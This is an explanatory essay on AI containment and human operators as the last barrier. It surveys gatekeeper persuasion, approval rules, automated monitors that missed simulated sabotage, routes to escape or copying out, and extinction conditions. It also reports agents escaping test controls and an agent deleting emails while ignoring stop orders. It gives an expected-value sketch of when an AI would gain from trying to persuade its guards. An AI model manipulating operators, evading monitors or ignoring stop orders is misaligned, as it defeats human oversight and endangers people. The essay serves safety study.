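# Human operators as the last physical barrier around a contained AI

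## What operators can do to a contained AI, and two ways they can refuse

Containment, or boxing as it was earlier known, means keeping an AI system within set limits on what it can reach, whom it can talk to and what it can change. It is proposed chiefly for systems whose abilities and aims their developers do not yet know. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore describe a boxed AI as one that cannot interact with the world at large except through limited communication with a "human liaison". Most containment plans include such a person. More broadly, an operator is a person with direct access to a system or its hardware who can carry out, deny or stop its actions. A gatekeeper is an operator who decides whether the contained system gets more access or is released.

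*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that powering down the hardware, which stops today's software, may not always stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most mental tasks). An AGI could understand its situation and work out how to keep running. The paper describes containment as the problem of making the off switch work and ensuring that what developers observe during a test is what the system really did. It also points out that developers would learn about an AGI's motives mainly by testing it, but the tests that could reveal whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) adds that containment is not a long-term solution, but allows time to develop systems with more robust properties, such as corrigibility, which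 is a system's disposition to let its operators correct it or switch it off.

Some writers use "confinement" to mean containment, but the glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) distinguishes the two. There, confinement covers only measures built into the AI system, which would include a software sandbox. Containment also covers measures in the world around the system, which would include a person ready to trip the circuit breaker.

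### What the operator controls

An operator can act on the system's behalf, for instance by moving a drive between machines or carrying out a laboratory step the system has described. An operator can also give it access by sharing a password, opening a port or connecting a cable. Finally, an operator can cut its power or network connection.

Suppose a technician works nights in a server room that houses a contained AI, with no cable connecting the racks to the outside world. A request appears on the maintenance console for her to run a network cable from one rack to a wall socket because a backup keeps failing. An hour later, her manager calls and tells her to cut the power to all the racks. She can safely handle the request by doing nothing, so she would block it even if she fell asleep at her desk. But the order requires her to act, perhaps despite some drawback and without a full explanation,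 so if she fell asleep, the machines would keep running.

The request may not look like an escape attempt. Babcock and colleagues warn that the acts that release an AI can seem harmless or unrelated, especially to non-experts who do not grasp the significance of "plugging things in". They see one advantage over ordinary office security, where any of thousands of employees may click on the wrong link. Very few people need direct contact with an AGI, so its developer can screen and train them. But those few may face far cleverer trickery than office workers do.

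### Why the operator comes last

The operator is the last barrier, after the software limits. In the design that Babcock and colleagues sketch, several dissimilar layers of software are nested, and a system can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones. Detectors alert the developers to such attempts, and the developers then shut the system down. The researchers had good reason to want more than one layer, because when they looked through public records of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines, every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

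As the last barrier, the operator also depends on an alarm to know when to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic tested an automated monitor that looks for sabotage by its models. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A technician relying on it would not have been alerted to those 20. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures do not measure how often real sabotage would go undetected.

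### Two kinds of refusal

A technician can refuse in two ways, with opposite effects on containment. She can refuse the AI by declining to do what it asks or needs, which keeps the barrier up. She can also refuse the containment plan by declining to do what containment requires, such as denying access or shutting the system down, which removes the barrier. The decisions about the cable and the power switch come at different moments, so her two choices can combine in four ways.

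| | She cuts the power (carries out the plan) | She leaves the power on (refuses the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| **She leaves the cable out (refuses the AI)** | The barrier holds: the system gains no access, and it stops. | The system gains nothing new but keeps running, with whatever access it already has. |
| **She plugs the cable in (complies with the AI)** | The stop works only if the system has not yet used the connection to copy itself or set off work elsewhere. | No human barrier remains, and safety depends on whatever software limits still hold. |

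The mixed cases are less obvious. If she refuses both the request and the order, nothing dramatic happens that night, but the system has time to try again, perhaps with the technician on the next shift. If she complies with both, the outcome depends on what happens in the hour between plugging in the cable and the telephone call. The categories also overlap when a technician knows that the plan forbids the cable and plugs it in anyway, because she has then broken the plan as well as done what the AI asked. She may just as well do it in good faith, believing that backups are part of her job.

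People could refuse a containment plan for many reasons. Babcock and colleagues mention an employee who releases an AI on purpose, out of ideological conviction. They also worry that developers will ignore or disable tripwires (monitors that shut a system down when they detect an anomaly) because of repeated false alarms. Money is another reason. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that when they saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. This is a partisan reading of the companies' motives, but the incentive is real enough, since switching off a data centre stops every customer's work along with the rogue agent's. In such a case, managers refuse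 to cut the power, and the technician never receives the order.

Refusing the plan is not always foolish either, because the alarm may be false or a hospital may depend on the same racks as the AI. The table shows only how an operator's choice affects the barrier, not whether an operator who doubts the order should have the last word.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

Engineers' design choices affect how much harm an inattentive operator does. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. The missing cable is a clear example, because the connection does not exist until the technician makes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. This would be the case if the cable were already in place and the AI could open the connection by itself, while the technician watched the traffic on a screen and could pull the plug.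 Her silence would then count as consent. Under a default-stop rule, activity halts unless a person confirms that it is safe to continue. For example, if an alarm goes off in the server room, the racks shut down unless the technician establishes within half an hour that it is false.

OpenAI announced a similar rule in August 2026, after agents in one of its tests had escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If its safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity, meaning the training run or evaluation in question, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). So even when everything works as intended, an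 hour can pass before the pause, and a person still has to carry it out. In that respect, OpenAI's staff are in the same position as the technician after the manager's call. Axios quotes the company's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the need for a person to carry out the pause. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

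Many real arrangements mix the types. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes an automated monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions as the model works and can stop a conversation. Because the monitor can miss things, the guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

An approval rule is only as strong as whatever enforces it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, told her own agent not to act without her approval. It deleted her emails in bulk anyway and ignored her repeated orders to stop, so she had to cut it off herself. The agent could disregard her rule because it was only an instruction, whereas in the server room a physical gap between a rack and a wall enforces the rule.

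A human operator can also have a role other than keeping the AI contained. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. An operator in the room reads its text and types back replies and rewards, and the run ends when the operator leaves. The agent seeks reward only within the current run and cannot affect the outside world until that run is over, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world. "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure", they write. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score. Their safety argument depends on the sealed room and the agent's short horizon. They acknowledge that the algorithm is far too demanding for any computer to run.

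### One building or many sites

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that stopping an AI at the level of a building or data centre could be "trivially easy", since someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist quoted in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, agrees for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. He expects much more difficulty once an AI has permission to act on other software and machines.

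Even a single building is harder to switch off from outside than from within. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, the case in which they think a power cut would be most wanted. They conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Cutting it at the electricity company may also fail to stop the system, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. The technician can shut off the backup supply too, if she knows where it is and is willing to do it.

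Shutting down the machines may also fail to stop the work. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that if an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, the money may move after the agent is off. The article also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the infrastructure that runs their models.

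Once copies of an AI exist elsewhere, no single operator can shut them all down. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security professor, told AFP in a story carried by NDTV that if an AI spread a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy simultaneously, "device by device by device". The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged all the servers internationally but still lost, because locking things down took them months and a very capable AI was by then hiding on a few computers. The result depends on the assumptions of the people who ran the exercise and isn't a forecast, but it shows why cutting the power late may achieve little.

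Vermeer's study of the distributed case, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and examines three drastic options: nuclear detonations in space whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. Covering the contiguous United States alone with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and computers inside buildings might still work. Vermeer finds none of the three likely to be reliable and concludes that prevention matters most. The decision also moves from the operators to other people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants played a committee of the US National Security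 Council.

This makes the 2 a.m. request more serious for the technician than it looks. A mistake about the power can still be corrected at 4 a.m. if the racks have no outside connection, but once the cable is plugged in, it may be impossible for her or anyone else in the building to correct.

### Kinds of evidence

No one has yet observed an operator guarding a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task, so the evidence on how far to rely on operators is indirect. Arguments about gatekeepers can suggest what a more capable system might try, but not how often it would work. Identifying the physical tasks for which an AI still needs people shows how much a refusal would hinder it, as long as robots and other tools cannot do those tasks. Researchers use formal models to derive when a machine would accept correction from a person who disagrees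 with it, given assumptions about what each of them knows and wants.

In experiments, real people play the guard, usually for an hour or two and for small stakes, while a human or a present-day model plays the AI. Studies of supervision in fields such as aviation have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence without enough checking, but they seldom involved machines that were trying to deceive anyone. Case reports describe people hesitating when the stakes were real, but there are few such reports, and they omit incidents that nobody noticed. Laws and company rules establish who may order a stop and who must obey, but not whether the operator will carry out the order.

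## Arguments about whether a guard can hold a more capable system

The best-known argument against relying on a guard is that the guard is the weakest part of the barrier, however secure the rest of it is. People build and test a contained AI to use it or learn about it, so some information must pass from the system to them. That information can change what they believe and want, and at least one of them can give the system more access. If the system is much better than they are at predicting how people react, it can choose what it communicates so that this person lets it out.

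A useful system almost certainly passes information to people, but it is much less certain that a very capable system could use that information to control a particular person who expects the attempt.

### The gatekeeper argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the problem one of its names, the "leakproof singularity". He uses "singularity" to mean a rapid rise in intelligence that occurs when each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one. *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators on his earlier article, describes leakproofing as confining a system so that it cannot escape, "at least in the early stages".

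Sealing an AI off completely would defeat the purpose of building it, since developers could learn nothing from it. If they watch it work inside a simulated world, what they learn affects what they do next, even if they never exchange a word with it. A system that has read enough human writing to know how people think, and that suspects somebody is watching, could tailor its behavior to them. To prevent this, developers would also have to limit what the system receives, by withholding texts about people and clues about who built it and why. This is more likely to work with early systems than with a superintelligence, which could infer more from whatever clues remained.

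In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, a design with a much narrower channel that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that controlling even an Oracle AI presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs but "not particularly safe". Besides traps and social engineering (manipulating people into breaching security), the paper lists the danger of people coming to depend on the oracle.

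Dependence on a contained AI can weaken containment without the AI persuading anyone. Suppose a company has relied on an oracle's answers for two years and has laid off the staff who used to do that work. The gatekeeper may turn down every request for more access and still find that no manager will approve a shutdown, even when the containment plan calls for one.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), where he proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that it "might delay" the harm from a singularity while people benefited from superintelligence. Much of his work on the problem concerns the channel between the system and the guard. According to the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, he classified levels of communication by how much information they carry, developed the idea of safe questions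 to put to an AGI, and devised a way of communicating that leaves no room for hidden messages. Babcock and colleagues found this encouraging because a narrow enough channel might stop even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous.

Ten yes/no answers can form only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages, so the developers could decide how to respond to each one before the system answers anything. A 2,000-character page that uses only 26 letters and a space can form 27²⁰⁰⁰ messages, a number with more than 2,800 digits. Nobody can prepare for each of those, so the guard has to read the page and judge it.

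Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but doubted his conclusion that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers thinks someone will probably produce an unconfined system more intelligent than humans anyway, in which case it is presumably better if the first one is benign. Under Yampolskiy's rule, the developer need not give anyone authority to release the system and can tell the staff to ignore every argument for doing so, though someone with physical access could still break the rule. If good evidence can justify release, the gatekeeper has to weigh what the system communicates, and the system may then mislead her.

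Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that an AGI might have incentives to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet and convince its developers to do dangerous things. In 2017 they were more hopeful about screening and training the few people in direct contact with it. Screening helps most with the risks that people bring with them. A developer can try to exclude ideologues and spies, and can look for people who make fewer mistakes under stress. Babcock and colleagues expect a laboratory with a working prototype to attract espionage.

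The effect of training is harder to predict against a system that nobody has yet encountered. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not yet explored countermeasures to the persuasion seen in role-played games, or studied how a system might get people to open a container by accident. Keeping the group of guards small also has a drawback, because a system trying to gain more access can concentrate on them. The group may also include more people than those assigned to talk to the system, since technicians and others work near the machines.

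### What isolation costs

A developer could avoid the problem by cutting the system off completely. If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* suggests burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. An AI kept like that would be "safe, but useless", since it could not cure a disease or invent anything for anyone. Babcock and colleagues sort the many arrangements between this and an open internet connection into three levels, by how much they burden their users.

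| Level of containment | Examples | Cost to the developer | Systems it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines | Small, with a simple setup | Less capable systems, or a project that might reach an AGI before anyone noticed |
| Medium | Extra real-time supervision with varied drills; no information about the researchers carried over between runs | Modest, within the same order of magnitude | Systems that may be close to human level |
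| Heavy | A few yes/no questions with shuffled answers; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | High enough to leave the developer behind its competitors | Superintelligence |

Under heavy containment, almost nothing that could persuade the guards gets through, while under light containment they may read whatever the system writes, all day. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers competing in a race would rule out heavy containment, and they doubt that light containment would suffice for a superintelligence. A company that moved quickly to a superintelligence could therefore rely most on its guards when they are most exposed to persuasion.

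*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that companies won't box their systems at all. AI developers train models on computers with internet connections, let them run code, and give them access to people's email and calendars, because such products make money. People soon can't monitor all the interactions. According to the website, a company that did constrain its AI tightly would lose control of the future to a more reckless one. Companies may well behave this way, but that does not settle whether a guard could hold a system that its developers had seriously tried to contain.

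Restricting what the system knows can conflict with making it safe in the longer run. Babcock and colleagues point out that the developers of a contained AGI control everything it learns from, so they can try to withhold information about the researchers, human psychology and the security software. But one way to make an AGI safe is value learning, in which the system learns what people value. This requires information about human preferences, which would also help the system manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues left open whether some body of information is sufficient for value learning but insufficient for manipulation.

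### A loyal operator who cannot check the work

If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a main objection to boxing that applies even if nobody gives in to the AI. It asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that is allowed to speak to only one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to obtain new technology. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, since the AI is helping her build what people could not build on their own. The AI can then, in effect, act in the physical world through her.

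The argument's two main premises are that the developers want results no human could produce unaided, and that to get them Alice must carry out steps whose full effects she cannot work out. If both are true, then just by doing her job, Alice lets the system affect the world in ways she has not approved. According to the website, people often mistake this for a claim that a clever AI could persuade even the most paranoid gatekeeper. The website states that a sufficiently smart AI probably could, but that its point is more general.

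In the gatekeeper argument, the guard fails by granting access that the plan forbids. Alice, by contrast, does only what the plan requires. She would pass any loyalty test, and training her to resist manipulation would make little difference, because nobody needs to manipulate her.

Suppose Alice's company asks the contained AI for a better controller for the cooling pumps in an office building. The system produces a circuit diagram and several thousand lines of code. Alice builds the controller, runs it for a month and finds that the pumps use less electricity. She has confirmed that the controller does what the company asked for, but not whether it does anything else, and she may have no way to find out. The website compares verifying a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick their examiners.

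Alice could restore the barrier by refusing to build anything she cannot check. No other kind of refusal answers the argument. If she only turned down requests for money, passwords or an internet connection, she would still build the pump controller, because her company ordered it. But a strict rule against unchecked designs would exclude inventions beyond human understanding, which are most of what the developers wanted a superintelligence for.

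How much it would throw away depends on how often people can check a result they could not have found. Sometimes checking is easy. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, software can check each step of a suitably written mathematical proof without insight into how the author found it. Alice could accept results like these from a system she did not trust.

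Alice may test whether a new drug or machine has the property she wants, but its other effects matter too, and no list of tests covers them all. The website is too sweeping when it says that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world in order to use it, because a company that accepted only checkable answers would keep some of the benefit at much less risk. But its argument is strong for its own examples of what developers hope for, which are curing cancer, revolutionising engineering and producing miraculous technology. It concludes that people would do better to look for AIs that want good outcomes than to keep an unaligned one in a box and try to use it.

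### RAND's reply

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who studied drastic responses to a rogue AI, has since become more hopeful about ordinary security. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They hope that safeguards based on limits in computation, information theory and physics could deny, delay and expose an attack by even a superintelligent agent, though they do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

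They illustrate this with a different Alice, not the engineer, who wants to send Bob a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. As AIvan becomes more capable, first finding stored keys and eventually inventing new physics, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

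The one-time pad is an example of a limit that holds against any intelligence. The message *M* and the key *K* are strings of zeros and ones. The sender combines them into a coded text *C* = *M* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal digits and 1 for two different ones. AIvan sees only *C*. But for any other message *M′* of the same length, there is a key *K′* = *C* ⊕ *M′* that would have produced the same coded text. Since every key was equally likely, *C* gives AIvan no reason to prefer one message to another, however hard AIvan thinks.

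That proof does not cover the people who hold the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people a "side channel", a way round the security protocol. They hypothesise that an AI relying on persuasion could not be sure of success and would risk detection. They recommend that organisations require several people to authorise an action and use shared-secret schemes. Such a scheme might divide a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, while any two together learn nothing about it.

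How much the risk of detection would deter an AI depends on its chances. Suppose an attempt at persuasion succeeds with probability *p*, and that someone notices a failed attempt with probability *d*. Let *G* be what the system gains from success and *L* what it loses if someone notices. On average, trying is worthwhile when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*dL*.

If the gain and the loss are equal and staff notice half of all failed attempts, the system should try only if its chance of success is above one in three. If they notice one in ten, the threshold falls to one in eleven. These figures are only illustrative and assume that the system weighs its prospects in this way, but they show that the deterrent weakens when staff miss failed attempts. It is also weak when a system expects its developers to delete it after the test, because the system then has little to lose. Staff will not always recognise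 a failed attempt. A technician on the night shift would probably report a plea to be set free, but she might never mention that she had ignored a request to connect a cable for a backup.

The RAND report's treatment of persuasion has drawn milder published criticism than the rest of the report. Critics agree that requiring several people to act together makes an AI's task harder, and they would like more such requirements, but they are not sure that these can reduce the AI's chance of success to almost nothing, as the report claims. Each additional person helps less if they would all fail for the same reason.

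The critics mainly object that many of the technical safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached equipment behind an air gap, a physical separation from outside networks. Shielded rooms and cryptography still depend on the people who use them, and a narrow channel may carry enough information to do harm. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that they expect safeguards to fail sometimes and want them to gain time. That is a fair answer to the general criticism, but a weaker defense of the report's stronger suggestion that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

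The report calls for repeated, thorough re-evaluation of security, which could take years. The critics doubt there would be enough time for this if AI abilities rose quickly. They also ask who would pay for such defences or insist on them while many decision-makers remain unconvinced of the danger.

The report is about protecting critical infrastructure from an AI that tries to attack it, whereas the older literature is about containing the AI where its developers run it. The critics recognise that protecting the targets has a large advantage, because it would also work against a criminal or a state that misused an obedient AI. But it loses the advantage that Babcock and colleagues saw in having only a few carefully chosen guards. Power plants, water supplies, weapons and transport all have their own staff, and the critics question whether anyone could surround all these targets with layers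 of reliable people.

Requiring more people to agree does little in the case of Alice the engineer. Five colleagues could all approve her pump controller without any of them being able to tell what else it does. An extra approver helps only if they can check something the others cannot, or if they will refuse approval because they can't tell what else the controller does.

### Influence over a forewarned person

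Those who think no guard could hold a superintelligence believe that a sufficiently intelligent system could almost certainly persuade a person, even one who had been warned. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion would remain uncertain enough that an attacker would have to consider the risk of failure and exposure.

Both sides make claims that are hard to disprove. If a gatekeeper holds out against a system, one can always say that the system was not "sufficiently" smart. In a role-played game mentioned in *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky talked a gatekeeper into releasing him. This shows that one person can persuade another, but not how the odds change with intelligence. The opposing claim that success is "not assured" is very weak, because it is true even of an attempt that works 99 times in 100. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards work only if the probability of success is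 low enough that a few additional people or a decent chance of detection makes a real difference.

A system is nearly certain to influence a guard only if some message would sway her and the system can find it and deliver it before anyone intervenes. Intelligence helps mainly with finding the message. Whether one exists depends partly on the guard and her instructions, and developers can restrict the channel used to deliver it. Finding it may also depend on how much the system has been able to observe. Babcock and colleagues report a disagreement about how much observation is needed. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues found too little theoretical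 work to settle the question.

Warning the guard that some request may be deceptive has limited value, because she still doesn't know which one. If her only task is to decide whether to release the system, she can refuse every time and lose only the benefits of releasing a safe one. But if she also passes on the system's ordinary work, as Alice does, treating every request as a trick would stop that work.

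An AI can be more capable than people in some ways but not others. Babcock and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of abilities, which separates social manipulation from hacking and technology research. They also note that Deep Blue, the superhuman chess computer, could not play noughts and crosses. An AI could be far better than people at engineering but no better than a good salesman at persuading them. A careful gatekeeper might well hold such a system, but Alice would still be unable to check its designs.

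## What a contained AI still needs people for

An AI that persuaded every guard to release it would still run on machines that people build, power and repair. This suggests a second human barrier, because the system would eventually stop running, no matter how intelligent it was, if those people stopped working for it.

For present-day AI, that is true in the long run. But a refusal that takes years to work gives little protection against a system that can do harm in a week, and a refusal that needs millions of people to agree may never happen.

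### What runs out first

Electricity is the most urgent need. If the technician in the server room shuts off both the mains and the backup supply, the racks stop at once. Cooling comes next, because busy chips slow down or shut off if their heat isn't removed. Replacing failed parts is less urgent, since a data centre can run for a long time with some of its machines broken. A system can also use its existing chips for years before it needs new ones.

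The people who could refuse are also in different positions. Power station workers supply the data centre by doing their ordinary jobs, which also keep homes and hospitals lit, so somebody has to throw a switch to cut off the AI's electricity. A technician who objects to the system can leave a broken server unrepaired.

| What the system needs | How soon it suffers without it | If the staff do nothing |
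|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or when the backup supply runs out | The machines keep running |
| Cooling | Soon after the fans or pumps stop | The cooling works until something in it breaks |
| Replacements for failed parts | Months or years, in a large cluster | The cluster slowly shrinks |
| New chips | Years | The system keeps the machines it has, but runs out of room to grow |

People can refuse by doing nothing, but that works slowly, and the fastest form of refusal would require someone to act. Failure records from large computing clusters give some idea of how long doing nothing would take to work.

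### How fast a cluster wears out

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Training stopped 466 times during one 54-day period. 419 of these stops were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the rest.

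The figure of three covers only getting the training run going again. Typically, software detects a faulty server, takes it out of use, brings in a spare and restarts the job from its last saved state. Someone still has to repair or replace the faulty server, and until they do, the cluster has one fewer spare.

Meta's engineers have since published a record of a larger job, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions, 78% of them again hardware-related. Faulty GPU memory caused 155 and cooling only two. Automation handled most of the interruptions well, but 37 came from numerical errors, in which a machine may produce wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced these errors to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

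Software is taking over some of this diagnosis as well. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test their diagnostic tool, it picked out the right server in 97.8% of cases. They have also made training less sensitive to failures, which they expect every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If the whole cluster stops for ten minutes each time, it does useful work only 44% of the time. Their new method restarts just the group of machines with the fault while the others carry on, which raises the useful share to 80%.

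Smaller operators rely more on their staff. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers, three of them spares, which had 17 failure events in 55 days. Automatic retries got the failed job running again in four of 12 sequences of attempts. Manual recovery succeeded less often, 12.5% of the time, although the numbers are small and the two methods may not have faced equally difficult failures. Some servers slowed the whole job without failing outright, and the operators found these only by noticing that some runs were slower than others.

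Some hardware failures can be fixed without anyone touching the machines. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often restarting training on the same hardware is enough. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at the technology company ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures did not require a visit to the machine room either, since software can often reset a chip or reboot a server remotely.

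When a part needs replacing, the wait can be long. In a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips described in *SIGMA* (2025), automation cut the average time to return a server to use from about 56 hours to five within six months. That figure was calculated as if replacement machines were available immediately. In practice, repair times depended mainly on when outside contractors could service the hardware. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of those failures needed vendor repair.

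These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a cluster would last if everybody refused to repair it. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the working machines fails for good each month. After *t* months, the share still working is

(1 − *f*)^*t*.

If 5% of the remaining machines fail each month, half are gone after about 13 and a half months. At 2%, that takes nearly three years. If the system can manage with a tenth of its original machines, it lasts almost four years at the higher rate and nine and a half at the lower. It could last longer than these estimates because some failed machines work again after a reset. It could also fail sooner, because a single fault in the power supply, the network or the cooling can stop many healthy machines at once.

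The training records also overstate an AI's fragility. A conventional training job needs all its machines to work at once, so one bad chip stops thousands of good ones. Running a finished model takes far fewer machines, and copies can run independently. A system whose only goal was to keep running could give up training and run for years on the parts of the cluster that still worked.

Leaving a cluster unrepaired therefore cannot replace the power switch. If the technician's manager wants the racks off tonight, waiting for them to wear out by 2029 does not help. The need for repairs matters more for plans that stretch over many years, including the most extreme one.

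### RAND's conditions for extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could kill every human being. Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tested the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors. They also found that engineered pathogens, or mass-produced greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, could in principle kill everyone, though either plan would be immensely hard to carry out.

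The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it, or in the wording that The Sociable gives, to "survive and operate without human maintainers"

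The attempt would fail if any of these conditions were missing. The last one is necessary because some communities would react by isolating themselves. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the AI would have to keep hunting survivors after society, including its power stations and repair crews, had begun to collapse.

This reasoning is sound for extinction but much less reassuring about anything short of it. An AI could escape, seize a company's computers or cause a catastrophe while people still kept its machines running. The condition also doesn't specify how long the system must keep running. If hunting down the survivors took two years, an unmaintained cluster might last that long, provided it still had electricity.

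The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under some pretext. It would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This assumes the hardest step, that the AI has already taken control. But an AI that had done so could use human labour for as long as it needed to and do without it only at the end.

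### When machines could do the upkeep

An AI that no longer needed people at all would be self-sufficient, a term Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, defines in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). A set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power sources and robots they depend on, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

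Just to keep running, such systems would have to use robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. To make more copies, they might at first shrink their own software to fit more copies on the same hardware. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI systems could run a power grid with robots but people still did the job, the AI might not be able to take over in time.

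Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with her, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap is in robotics. Manufacturers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but they are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks better AI to control them would fix most of this. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too, because no robot matches the human hand's fine sense of touch, and because a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week costs too much to run. He gives the example of small delivery robots that seemed to work well on a university campus. Six years later the company was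 much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

Lee's point about repair is a particular problem for an AI that wants to do without human help, because every robot it uses is another machine that breaks down. Robots can repair other robots, but only while they have spare parts and can make repairs faster than they wear out.

Chips are another difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn by trial and error, doing the work badly at first. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-replicating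 machines, though neither she nor Lee can estimate with much confidence how long that would take.

Both sets of dates are personal judgements, and the interview includes no count of the jobs robots would have to take over. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it needs. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

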